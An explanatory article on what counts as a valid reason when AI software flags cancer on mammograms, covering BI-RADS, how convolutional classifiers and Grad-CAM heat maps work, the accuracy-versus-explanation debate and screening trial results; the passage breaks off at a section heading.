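# What counts as a valid reason when an AI flags cancer on an X-ray

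## What an X-ray classifier does and what a reason for its answer could be

Hospitals increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) software to help find cancer on X-rays. The software is a classifier, a trained model that takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as "cancer". It usually gives the radiologist, the doctor who interprets medical images, a number and a mark on the image, but no reason for the number. Clinicians, engineers and regulators disagree about what explanation, if any, doctors and patients should get. Here, "explanation" means anything that someone offers as the reason for a classifier's output on one image, such as a coloured overlay, a sentence, a comparison with an older case, or a record of how often the software has been right.

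### How radiologists read a mammogram

A mammogram is a low-dose X-ray of the breast. A mammographer presses each breast in turn between two plates and, in the English screening programme, takes one image from the top and one from the side. According to NHS England's *Your guide to NHS breast screening*, 96 of every 100 people screened need nothing further. The programme recalls the other 4 for more tests, and 1 of those 4 has breast cancer. The tests may be a physical examination, more mammograms, an ultrasound scan or a biopsy, in which a doctor takes a small sample of tissue. DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* notes that some countries require two radiologists to interpret each mammogram. Where earlier mammograms exist, the radiologist compares the new images with them, because a change in the breast can matter more than how it looks in a single image.

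Radiologists in the United States and elsewhere use the vocabulary of BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's (ACR) Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, to describe what they find. The current manual, released in December 2025 (ACR, 2025), covers four main kinds of finding.

A mass is a three-dimensional lump that bulges outward along at least part of its edge. Much of the information about a mass comes from its margin. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) calls a margin circumscribed if at least three quarters of it is sharply defined, indistinct if some or all of it has no clear boundary, and spiculated if lines radiate from the mass. Smooth, round lumps with clear edges are often harmless cysts, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Mammograms*, while a jagged outline may call for more tests.

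Calcifications are deposits of calcium too small to feel. Many look typically benign, such as the parallel tracks along blood vessels. Others are suspicious, some shapes much more than others. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) gives malignancy rates of 50 to 70% for fine linear or branching calcifications and roughly 7 to 29% for the other suspicious shapes.

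An asymmetry is an area of dense tissue in one breast that does not meet the definition of a mass. If it appears in only one of the two views, it is often overlapping normal tissue. A focal asymmetry appears in both views, and one that is new or growing is a reason for suspicion. Biopsies of such findings have shown cancer in up to 42.9% of cases. Architectural distortion is a pulling or puckering of the normal tissue pattern with no definite mass.

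The radiologist then assigns a category, which ties the finding to a likelihood of cancer and a next step.

| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: incomplete | none assigned yet | more images, or comparison with earlier ones |
| 1: negative | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 2: benign finding | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3: probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
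| 4A: low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | biopsy |
| 4B: moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | biopsy |
| 4C: high suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | biopsy |
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | biopsy |
| 6: cancer already proven by biopsy | not applicable | treatment |

A report in these terms already contains a reason. "Irregular mass, spiculated margin, upper outer left breast, category 4C" names a visible feature, gives its location and links it to a rate of malignancy. A colleague can look at the same spot and disagree. Kaplan and Aydemir report that, under the previous edition, agreement between readers was only moderate for the more complicated shapes, so the human standard used to judge the software is itself somewhat loose.

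### From pixels to a score

To a computer, a mammogram is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The usual kind of image classifier, a convolutional neural network, passes a small grid of weights called a filter over this larger grid. At each position it multiplies every pixel under the filter by the weight on top of it and adds up the results:

$$z_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

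Here $x$ stands for the pixels, $w$ for the weights, and $z_{ij}$ for the result at one position. Suppose a filter has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. The sum is 0 over a patch of even brightness. If each row of the patch instead has the values 10, 10 and 200, dark on the left and bright on the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570. The filter therefore detects vertical edges, and the grid of its results, called a feature map, shows where they are.

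One layer of the network has many filters. A simple function follows, often one that turns negative results into zero, and then a step called pooling shrinks the maps. The next layer applies its own filters to these maps instead of to the pixels, so its features are patterns of patterns. *Predictive modelling of brain disorders with magnetic resonance imaging*, a review of networks that classify brain scans, describes the result as increasingly abstract representations of the image. At the end the network combines the last set of features, $h_1$ to $h_n$, into one number, commonly like this:

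$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_1h_1 + \dots + v_nh_n + c)}}$$

The formula turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. A manufacturer may then convert that number to a scale of 1 to 10 or 1 to 100.

A computer sets the weights through training, usually starting from random values. It runs the network on images with known answers, measures the error, and nudges every weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller, over and over. Nothing in this procedure specifies spiculation or calcium, so the network can learn any pattern that helps predict the label. That includes a shortcut, which is a feature that is correlated with the label in the training images but is not a sign of the disease.

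The engineers can print out every weight and the complete calculation for any image. That calculation is a true account of how the score arose, but a person can't follow it or compare it with what they know about breasts. A person may be able to understand a filter in the first layer, like the edge detector above. But a weight deep in the network multiplies a feature that is itself a mixture of earlier mixtures, and a large network has millions of such weights.

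Some researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to help interpret the first. It re-expresses the model's internal values using a much longer list of units, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each unit will stand for one recognisable pattern. *Mammo-SAE* (Nakka, 2025) did this for a model trained on mammograms and their written reports. The most active units often matched regions that experts had marked as masses or suspicious calcifications, while others revealed confounding factors that influenced the model's decisions. *Mammo-FM* (2025) used 16,384 units, eight times the number of original features, and a classifier working from these units performed almost as well as before. A network's internal values can therefore be partly interpreted, though many units may match nothing a radiologist has a word for.

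### What the software puts on the screen

According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2024) clearance summary, Transpara 2.1, from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, marks groups of calcifications and suspicious soft tissue and gives each marked region a score from 1 to 100. It also gives the whole examination a score from 1 to 10 or a label of "low", "intermediate" or "elevated". Lunit INSIGHT MMG, from South Korea, shows a heat map, a coloured overlay on the image, with an abnormality score for each breast. According to its FDA clearance document, physicians should look at this output only after finishing their own first reading. Lunit states in a leaflet that the score expresses the AI's confidence and not the severity of the disease.

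MammoScreen 5, from the French company Therapixel, goes a little further. For each finding it gives a type (mass or asymmetry, distortion, calcifications), the quadrant, the depth and the distance from the nipple, and it can place these in a draft report. According to the FDA summary, the highest-scoring finding in a breast sets that breast's score, and the highest-scoring finding overall sets the score for the case. A radiologist who wonders why a case scored 9 can therefore learn which finding scored 9, but not why that finding did. The label "mass or asymmetry" is much less specific than the shape, margin and density that a radiologist would give as grounds for suspicion.

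### One patient, several questions

An invented patient, aged 58 and with no symptoms, comes for a routine mammogram. The software labels her examination "elevated" and marks a spot in the upper outer part of her left breast, with a region score of 91 out of 100. A radiologist looks at the images, and the clinic recalls her. When she asks why, she could mean at least four things.

- *Why did the model give this score?* This is a question about a calculation. The true answer cites whatever in the image or the model produced the number, however silly it may be as medicine: the edge of a lump, or a texture typical of one manufacturer's machine.
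- *Why should anyone believe it?* Here the answer is a track record. In the tests that the FDA summary reports for ordinary digital mammograms, the "elevated" threshold caught 80.8% of cancers and wrongly flagged 3% of examinations without cancer. If those rates held in a population where 1 woman in 100 has cancer, then among 10,000 women the software would flag about 81 with cancer and 297 without. Her chance of having cancer, on the score alone, would be about one in five.
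- *What in my breast is abnormal?* This concerns tissue, and more images or a biopsy will settle it. The answer may well be "nothing", since most women whom a clinic recalls do not have cancer.
- *Why are you calling me back?* Now she is asking about a decision that people made. Part of the answer is where they set the threshold. At a more sensitive setting the same software caught 97.4% of cancers, at the price of wrongly flagging 30% of the examinations without cancer. Someone has to choose how many healthy women to worry for each extra cancer found.

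A good answer to one of these questions may not answer another. The one-in-five figure gives her a reason to come back but adds no information about her breast beyond the score. A biopsy might find a tumour at the marked spot even though the score came mostly from the texture of the scanner's images. In that case, the recall would have been lucky because the software's "reason" was a bad one.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

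An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what in the image or the model produced the output, and plausible if it looks right to a person with medical knowledge. These properties are easy to confuse. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists by Gorkem Durak, Ulas Bagci and colleagues, stresses that an explanation can have either one without the other.

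Chest X-rays provide a clear example of an explanation that is faithful but not plausible. Some models that detect a collapsed lung have relied on the chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. A heat map that highlighted the tube would look absurd to a radiologist, but it would correctly show what the model relied on. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a classifier separates sick from healthy patients by the patient information printed in the background, and the explanation highlights that information.

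In the reverse case, suppose the 58-year-old's image shows a spiculated mass and the heat map highlights exactly that spot, but her score came from features peculiar to one manufacturer's machine. Mammography models have learned such features when all their training images came from a single vendor. The heat map then looks plausible but doesn't show what produced the score. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* rates this as arguably the more worrying failure, because nobody can tell it from a faithful explanation by looking, whereas an implausible heat map at least makes a radiologist suspicious. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, researchers have to change the model or the image, such as by deleting the highlighted region, and check whether the score changes as it should.

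How an explanation is produced also matters. Engineers compute a post-hoc explanation after the fact, for a model that was not built to give one. Most heat maps are post-hoc. An interpretable model reaches its answer through steps that a person can read and check. For example, one mammography design first makes a coarse map of the whole image, then picks out a few patches for closer analysis and bases its answer on both. Such models are attractive because the readable steps are part of the calculation, whereas a post-hoc method has to reconstruct the calculation from outside. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* (Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 14 published studies that met its criteria. Six used models with interpretability built in, five used post-hoc maps, and three ranked the influence of measured features. Products in clinics rely more heavily on post-hoc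 methods.

Mammograms are difficult for either approach. Pesapane and colleagues point out that the evidence may be a few specks or a distortion with no object at its centre, or may be spread over several views and both breasts. It may also come from comparison with an earlier examination. Transpara 2.1 can use earlier mammograms to adjust the regions it marks as suspicious. Part of the reason for a mark on this year's image could therefore be that last year's looked different, which an overlay on a single image cannot show.

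### What people want the reasons for

How much these properties matter depends on what the explanation is for. A radiologist trying to catch an error needs a faithful explanation, because she can set aside a score that came from a scanner artefact only if the explanation reveals the artefact. Someone learning from the software also needs a faithful explanation, even if it sometimes seems implausible, since a sign of cancer that no radiologist has yet described would look wrong at first. Developers learn from explanations too, and Lago and colleagues observe that developers want causes they can act on, such as an imbalance in the training data, while a clinician mainly wants to know whether to rely on the output.

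A doctor who takes responsibility for a report needs something different from an explanation. Radiologists remain professionally accountable for their judgements even where the law spreads liability among hospitals and manufacturers, so a doctor who signs a report needs grounds that she can state and defend as her own. The patient also needs an explanation in order to consent. If a doctor offers the 58-year-old a biopsy, the patient needs to know how likely cancer is and what the doctor has found so that she can weigh the biopsy against waiting, and even a perfectly faithful list of feature values would not help her do that.

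These purposes have led to six views of what should count as a reason. The simplest is that well-tested accuracy is reason enough, as it is for many drugs whose workings doctors do not fully understand. Another is that the software should show where in the image the suspected cancer is, so that a radiologist can look for herself. Some researchers think a location is not enough and want the model to reason in radiologists' own terms, from margins and calcifications to a verdict. Others want a cause, meaning something that would have changed the score if it had been different. A fifth view, made possible by models that handle both images and language, is that the AI should explain its answer in words. The last is that the patient should get grounds she can understand and challenge.

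## The view that tested accuracy is reason enough

The simplest of the six views is that a doctor has reason enough to act on a classifier's flag once careful trials show that doing so finds more cancers without harming more healthy women. Nobody has to know how the software arrived at the score. People who hold this view can still think explanations are useful to engineers and auditors, but they deny that a hospital should wait for one before using a well-tested tool. Several of them think current explanations do harm.

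### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London used the history of medicine to argue that experts cannot always justify a recommendation from knowledge of causes. Structural engineers know the loads and materials well enough to calculate whether a bridge will stand, but London argues that much of medicine lacks this kind of knowledge. Because patients got better, doctors could justify prescribing aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and using lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain.

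London adds that when little is known about causes, a persuasive explanation can be worse than none. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy, which removes the breast along with the muscle and lymph nodes around it, because they believed that cutting out as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. Any surgeon could state this theory clearly, but clinical trials eventually showed that it was false, after women had undergone a disfiguring operation because of it.

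London concludes that preferring readable but less accurate models leads to missed diagnoses and needless tests for patients. He wants regulators to restrict each system to the specific task where tests have shown it is accurate, and to audit it as conditions change.

A well-known case shows why the restriction to a specific task matters. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as at lower risk than others. They were less likely to die, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the case, took it as a reason to prefer a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under usual care but was the wrong tool for deciding who needs intensive care, and that the remedy is to test each use separately. But someone has to suspect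 a problem before designing a test to reveal it, and an odd rule about asthma is much easier to notice in a readable model.

### Justified belief without opening the box

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, question how much a doctor would gain from an explanation. Suppose a classifier for skin cancer comes with a second program that relates its diagnoses to the size, shape and colour of the mole. The doctor finds this explanation appealing and believes it shows how the classifier works. But the second program is also too complex for her to check, and it may ignore variables that matter or add bias. A third program to explain the second would raise the same doubt.

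Their way out is "computational reliabilism". A person is justified in believing a system's result if the process behind it gives trustworthy results most of the time, whether or not anyone can follow that process. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with real data;
- robustness analysis, which checks that a result is not an artefact of how the engineers set up the model;
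- the record of earlier successes and failures;
- the judgement of experts in the field.

Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent, because they say reliabilism does not require transparency but elsewhere in the same article call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In a later reply, *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) present reliabilism as a genuine alternative to transparency and give a list of indicators that others may extend. On that reading, insight into the model is welcome, but only as extra evidence.

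They also claim only that tested accuracy justifies believing a prediction, which leaves open how to act on it. Suppose an algorithm reliably predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both accept the prediction, and both are trying to keep the baby safe. Likewise, a radiologist may accept the software's estimate for the 58-year-old with the flagged mammogram and still have to work out with her whether a biopsy is worth it.

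### The case against the explanations on offer

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object to post-hoc explanations in particular. As they describe it, the usual method trains a second, simpler algorithm to imitate the outputs of the first. The imitation must be imperfect, since otherwise the simple algorithm could replace the complex one. A doctor who reads it gets "ersatz understanding", the impression of knowing why the model gave its answer. Changing a few pixels in the image may produce a very different explanation. An investigator who relies on these approximations after a mistake may end up further from its cause. Many heat maps don't fit this description because they are computed from the network's own internal values, but they can also mislead.

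Babic and colleagues do not apply this criticism to interpretable models. They would even require an interpretable model where software helps to ration something scarce, such as dialysis machines, because patients are owed a fair procedure with rules fixed in advance. But they expect that requiring explainable models for reading images would rule out the most accurate ones. Much of their case depends on that expectation, because their argument gives no reason to prefer a black box over an interpretable model that reads mammograms equally well.

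*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions for individual patients. Instead of explanations, it recommends rigorous validation, both internal (on unseen cases from the same source as the training data) and external (on cases from elsewhere). Marzyeh Ghassemi does see a role for explanations in auditing. According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's account of a talk she gave in 2020, auditors can use them to find flaws and biases, while doctors need to know when the model is likely to be wrong.

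### Whether radiologists meet the same standard

Supporters also accuse their opponents of a double standard. A radiologist learns to recognise cancer from thousands of images and cannot put all of that skill into words. London compares a clinician's judgement to a model stored in the neural network of the clinician's brain, where colleagues can't inspect it. The reasons people give afterwards may be rationalisations, and several can fit the same decision. Durán and Jongsma cite Zerilli and colleagues, who reject two assumptions behind the demand for explanations: that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers, and that anyone can effectively inspect human decisions. Doctors also take responsibility for results from MRI scanners, though they could not fully explain how the scanners work.

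One reply is that a radiologist's stated reason can be useful even if it misdescribes how she reached her judgment. A second reader can compare a BI-RADS description with the image, but a score of 91 alone gives them nothing to check. A colleague can also ask the radiologist questions, such as whether she considered the scar from an earlier operation.

Another reply is that a product installed in a hundred hospitals can repeat one mistake in all of them, whereas two radiologists often miss different things, which is one reason for double reading. The product may also make mistakes no radiologist would, since classifiers have relied on shortcuts such as a hospital's marker on the film. Véliz and colleagues add that aspirin's mechanism stays constant, while many algorithms change as they receive new data. They also say that people decide how to build an algorithm and could build it differently,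 whereas how aspirin works is a fact of nature.

Demanding a complete account of the model's inner workings is a double standard, because no radiologist could give such an account of her own mind. But radiologists make claims about the breast that a colleague can check every day, so it is fair to ask only that much of the model.

### What the trials tested

Results can replace reasons only if the results are good. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The largest real-world study is PRAIM, which followed 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection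 in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes it.

| Result | MASAI, with AI | MASAI, without AI | PRAIM, with AI | PRAIM, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 | not measured | not measured |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% | not measured | not measured |
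| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% | not measured | not measured |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | not listed | not listed | 17.9% | 14.9% |

MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those with the top score of 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious regions but were given no reasons for them. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that this arrangement cut the reading workload by 44%.

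The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. They give the best available count of the cancers that screening missed, which is needed to calculate sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and missed 1.55, a sensitivity of about 80.5% (6.4 out of 7.95).

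The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its goal. It did not show that AI lowers the rate, because the confidence interval also includes a modest increase. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported the result as a 12% reduction.

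AI support found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. The next screening would probably have caught many of the other tumours. Some might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. The expert panel thinks a real benefit is more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The PRAIM results are more concerning. Of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to a milk duct, which in some women would never become invasive.

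PRAIM's radiologists used software from the German company Vara, whose staff were among the study's authors. The software tagged the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist and had a "safety net" for the most suspicious ones. A radiologist first read the images without help. If she called a safety-net examination unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspected region, and she had to accept or reject the alert. It appeared in 2,233 examinations. Radiologists accepted it in 1,077, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer.

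The study was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it mainly for examinations already tagged "normal". Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this statistically. Before the correction, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without. After it, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but MASAI is firmer evidence because it used random assignment.

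Both studies compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. Neither compared a score alone with a score plus a marked location, so they can't show that doctors would do as well without the marks. Their results support the whole arrangement, in which a radiologist still looks at the images.

Few products have met the standard of evidence that MASAI sets. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the American market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device and usually no clinical trial. When a product has had no trial like MASAI, supporters of this view have much less to offer in place of an explanation.

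### What accuracy tells one patient

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer. That is close to the 6.2 per 1,000 whom doctors diagnosed in PRAIM. The classifier flags 5.4 of the 6 women with cancer. It also flags 5% of the 994 women without cancer, which is 49.7. Of about 55 flagged women, 5 or 6 therefore have cancer:

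$$P(\text{cancer} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.90 \times 0.006}{0.90 \times 0.006 + 0.05 \times 0.994} \approx 0.098$$

A flagged woman thus has roughly a 10% chance of having cancer, because healthy women so greatly outnumber women with cancer that even a small error rate among the healthy produces most of the flags. Someone who hears "95% specificity" may easily think that the chance is 95%.

The figure is still useful, and a doctor can explain what it means in a minute. The flag raises the woman's estimated chance of cancer about sixteenfold, from 0.6% to 9.8%. That is near the top of BI-RADS category 4A, where the usual next step is a biopsy. A woman without a flag has a chance of about 1 in 1,600.

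However, the chance that a flag is correct depends on how common cancer is among the people tested. In a clinic for women with symptoms, where 100 in every 1,000 had cancer, the same classifier would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 45, so a flagged woman would have a 67% chance of having cancer. The correct thing to tell the patient would be quite different in the two cases, even if the software and the image were identical.

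### Where a track record runs out

Accuracy can also change from one setting to another. If a hospital's new X-ray machines lowered the classifier's specificity from 95% to 90%, a patient flagged at screening would have a 5% chance of cancer instead of 10%, but the flag would look the same on the screen. This problem occurs in practice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 mammograms from five services of Britain's National Health Service. When the researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough that the threshold for a flag needed recalibration.

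The software also changes over time, and Vara updated its AI models three times during PRAIM alone. The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared versions of one product. Version 1.7 gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 to 93.5%. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, so its results do not automatically carry over to a later version, even one that looks better.

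Changes in the patients can also undermine a track record. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that correctly treats patients from one postcode as being at higher risk of serious cancer because of a toxic factory there. When the factory closes, the risk falls, but the algorithm doesn't adjust and so overstates how serious their cancers are. The surgery that follows may be unnecessary but look successful, because the surgeon removed a tumour and the patient lived. They argue that only randomised trials would reveal the overtreatment.

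Supporters of the view can accept all of this and answer with more testing, since London and Ghassemi both call for audits. But more testing would not help a radiologist tell which alerts are correct. Of the 55 women flagged in the example, about 50 are healthy, and the software's track record is the same for all 55. PRAIM's radiologists faced this task 2,233 times and rejected the alert in 1,156 cases. The software's overall accuracy cannot have guided those choices, so the radiologists had to look again at the marked region. Eisemann and colleagues do not know how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

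### Uncertainty estimates for single cases

Someone who holds the accuracy view can also estimate how reliable the system is in each case. A common method trains several networks from different random starting weights and compares their answers. Suppose five networks score one mammogram 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and another 0.45, 0.62, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.99. Both average 0.80, but the second average deserves less trust because the networks disagree more. Durán and Jongsma, responding to a suggestion by the philosopher Thomas Grote, accept such estimates as a further indicator of reliability, though not as sufficient on their own.

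Researchers presented a version for mammography at the conference of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) that ended on 3 December 2026. Hall (2026) reports in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* that their framework sorts cases into three zones. A positive AI result is reliable in the "rule-in" zone, and a negative one is reliable in the "rule-out" zone. In the uncertain zone, radiologists should rely on their own judgement, according to the framework. Manisha Bahl, a breast radiologist on the team, said that confident but wrong AI results can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's result without checking it.

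Average sensitivity was 95% with the framework (the article's summary gives 93%), 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% with no AI. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that were correct, was 94.6%, 71.1% and 66.4% respectively. Specificity and positive predictive value did not differ significantly between AI-assisted and unassisted reading. The clear gain was therefore that readers missed fewer cancers, and the study did not show that the framework helps with the 50 healthy women in the example. The test cases were also very different from those in ordinary screening. About a third of the cases called negative without AI had cancer, whereas in a screening population almost every negative result is correct. Bahl called for larger reader studies and for validation in diverse screening populations.

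PRAIM had already tested something similar on a large scale. Vara's software labelled an examination only when the model's confidence was high, leaving about 39% of those in the AI group with neither a "normal" tag nor a safety-net trigger. The error rate was very low, but radiologists still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations that the software had tagged "normal" with high confidence.

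An uncertainty estimate still describes a group of cases, though a smaller and better-chosen one. It can also fail in a way that is hard to notice, because if five networks learn the same shortcut from the same training images, they will agree and all be wrong. Nor does the estimate show a radiologist what is uncertain about a case. *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI* (2025) therefore proposes combining uncertainty estimates with explanations and presenting both in a form doctors can use.

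## The view that a reason shows where in the image the cancer is

When a radiologist in PRAIM disagreed with the software's safety net, the alert marked a region of the mammogram, and she looked at it again before deciding. People who hold the location view think such a mark is the reason she needs. She has spent years learning what cancer looks like, so if the software shows her the place, she can see for herself whether a margin is spiculated or a line of calcifications branches. If she gets only a score of 91, she has to search the images again for something she may already have missed.

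*The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) points out that human readers in Britain's screening programme already mark the spot when they score a breast as suspicious, so that colleagues who settle a disagreement can follow their "working out". Taib and colleagues want developers to test whether AI also locates the cancer correctly, since software that flags the correct breast because of a harmless spot elsewhere in it has not found the cancer.

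Some displays mark benign lesions as well as suspected cancers. The system in *Deep Learning-Based Breast Cancer Detection in Mammography* (2025), a Thai study, gives each breast separate scores for masses, calcifications and other findings. It also overlays heat maps on the image, with benign lesions in blue or dotted lines so they don't distract from the suspicious ones.

### Boxes and heat maps

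A mark on the screen can come from a detector or a heat map. Engineers train a detector on images where radiologists have drawn boxes around the lesions. It learns to return a box's coordinates with a score. Because the box is part of its output, testers can count a misplaced box as an error. A segmentation network also learns to locate lesions, but it marks them pixel by pixel.

A post-hoc heat map starts with a classifier that engineers trained on whole-image labels, such as "cancer" or "no cancer", which don't show where the lesions are. A separate program works back through the network's calculation to estimate which regions raised the score. Radiologists don't have to outline thousands of lesions for this method, but the location is inferred from the model's calculation and can be wrong even when the score is right.

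A detector's box may itself need explaining, since it does not show what in the image led the detector to draw it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) examines heat maps that researchers compute to explain such boxes.

### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Most heat maps for mammography come from Grad-CAM or one of its variants. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) based the method on the feature maps of a network's last convolutional layer. These maps hold the network's most abstract patterns but still record where in the image each one occurred.

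The program first computes a gradient for every position in a feature map, which is the amount by which the cancer score would rise if the value at that position rose slightly. (The score here is the raw total, before the network squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1.) Averaging these gradients over the whole map gives the map a single weight. A positive weight means that the pattern counts towards cancer, and a negative weight means that it counts against. The program then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and sets every negative value to zero:

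$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}} \qquad\qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

Here $y$ is the cancer score, $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $Z$ is the number of positions in each map, $\alpha_k$ is the map's weight, and $L$ is the heat map.

Suppose a tiny network has two feature maps, each with two rows and two columns. One responds to jagged edges and has a 4 in the top left. The other responds to smooth, sharply defined outlines and has a 2 in the bottom right. Their weights are 0.5 and −1:

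$$0.5\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + (-1)\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-2\end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heat map is bright in the top left and blank everywhere else. It doesn't show the evidence against cancer in the bottom right, so that corner looks the same as the two where the network found nothing. If the network adds up the weighted values, the total is 2 − 2 = 0, which gives a score of 0.5. A patient without the smooth outline would have a total of 2 and a score of 0.88, but would get the same heat map.

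Selvaraju and colleagues dropped the negative values to show only what counts towards the chosen class. They reasoned that negative regions probably belong to other classes, and found that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object. That makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but a radiologist often weighs signs for and against cancer in the same lump, and the map can't show the signs against it.

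Grad-CAM maps are also coarse. The networks in the original paper produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, so on a chest X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell would be about 140 pixels across. Software commonly rescales the colours for each image so that the strongest value is always the brightest, which gives even a healthy breast a hot spot. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, compared maps from several methods. Most highlighted the lesion in a malignant example, though Grad-CAM's map was more diffuse. In an example with no lesion, the highlighted areas varied much more between methods.

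### How heat maps compare with radiologists' outlines

In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues published a large comparison of heat maps with radiologists. They used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients and ten labels, including an enlarged heart, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard. Three others outlined the same findings to show how closely one expert can be expected to match another. The researchers tested seven heat map methods and averaged the maps from 30 trained networks to help each method perform as well as possible.

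They measured overlap, the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together, and hit rate, how often the hottest point of the map falls inside the standard outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 24.0% lower than the three radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where overlap was 76.2% lower and the hit rate 65.9% lower. Grad-CAM beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material) and atelectasis (partly collapsed lung).

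The maps did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular. This is unfortunate because a radiologist needs more help finding a small, irregular lesion, which she might miss, than an enlarged heart. Overlap tended to be better when the model's predicted probability was higher, but the correlation was weak (0.285 across all findings).

The results for support devices are the most puzzling. The networks recognised them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.969. (AUC measures how well scores separate two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Yet the map's hottest point fell on the device only 35.5% of the time, compared with over 90% for radiologists. The networks may have recognised these patients by something other than the device, or they may have used the device and the map was wrong. Saporta and colleagues concluded that overlap alone cannot distinguish between these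 two explanations.

### Scrambling the model

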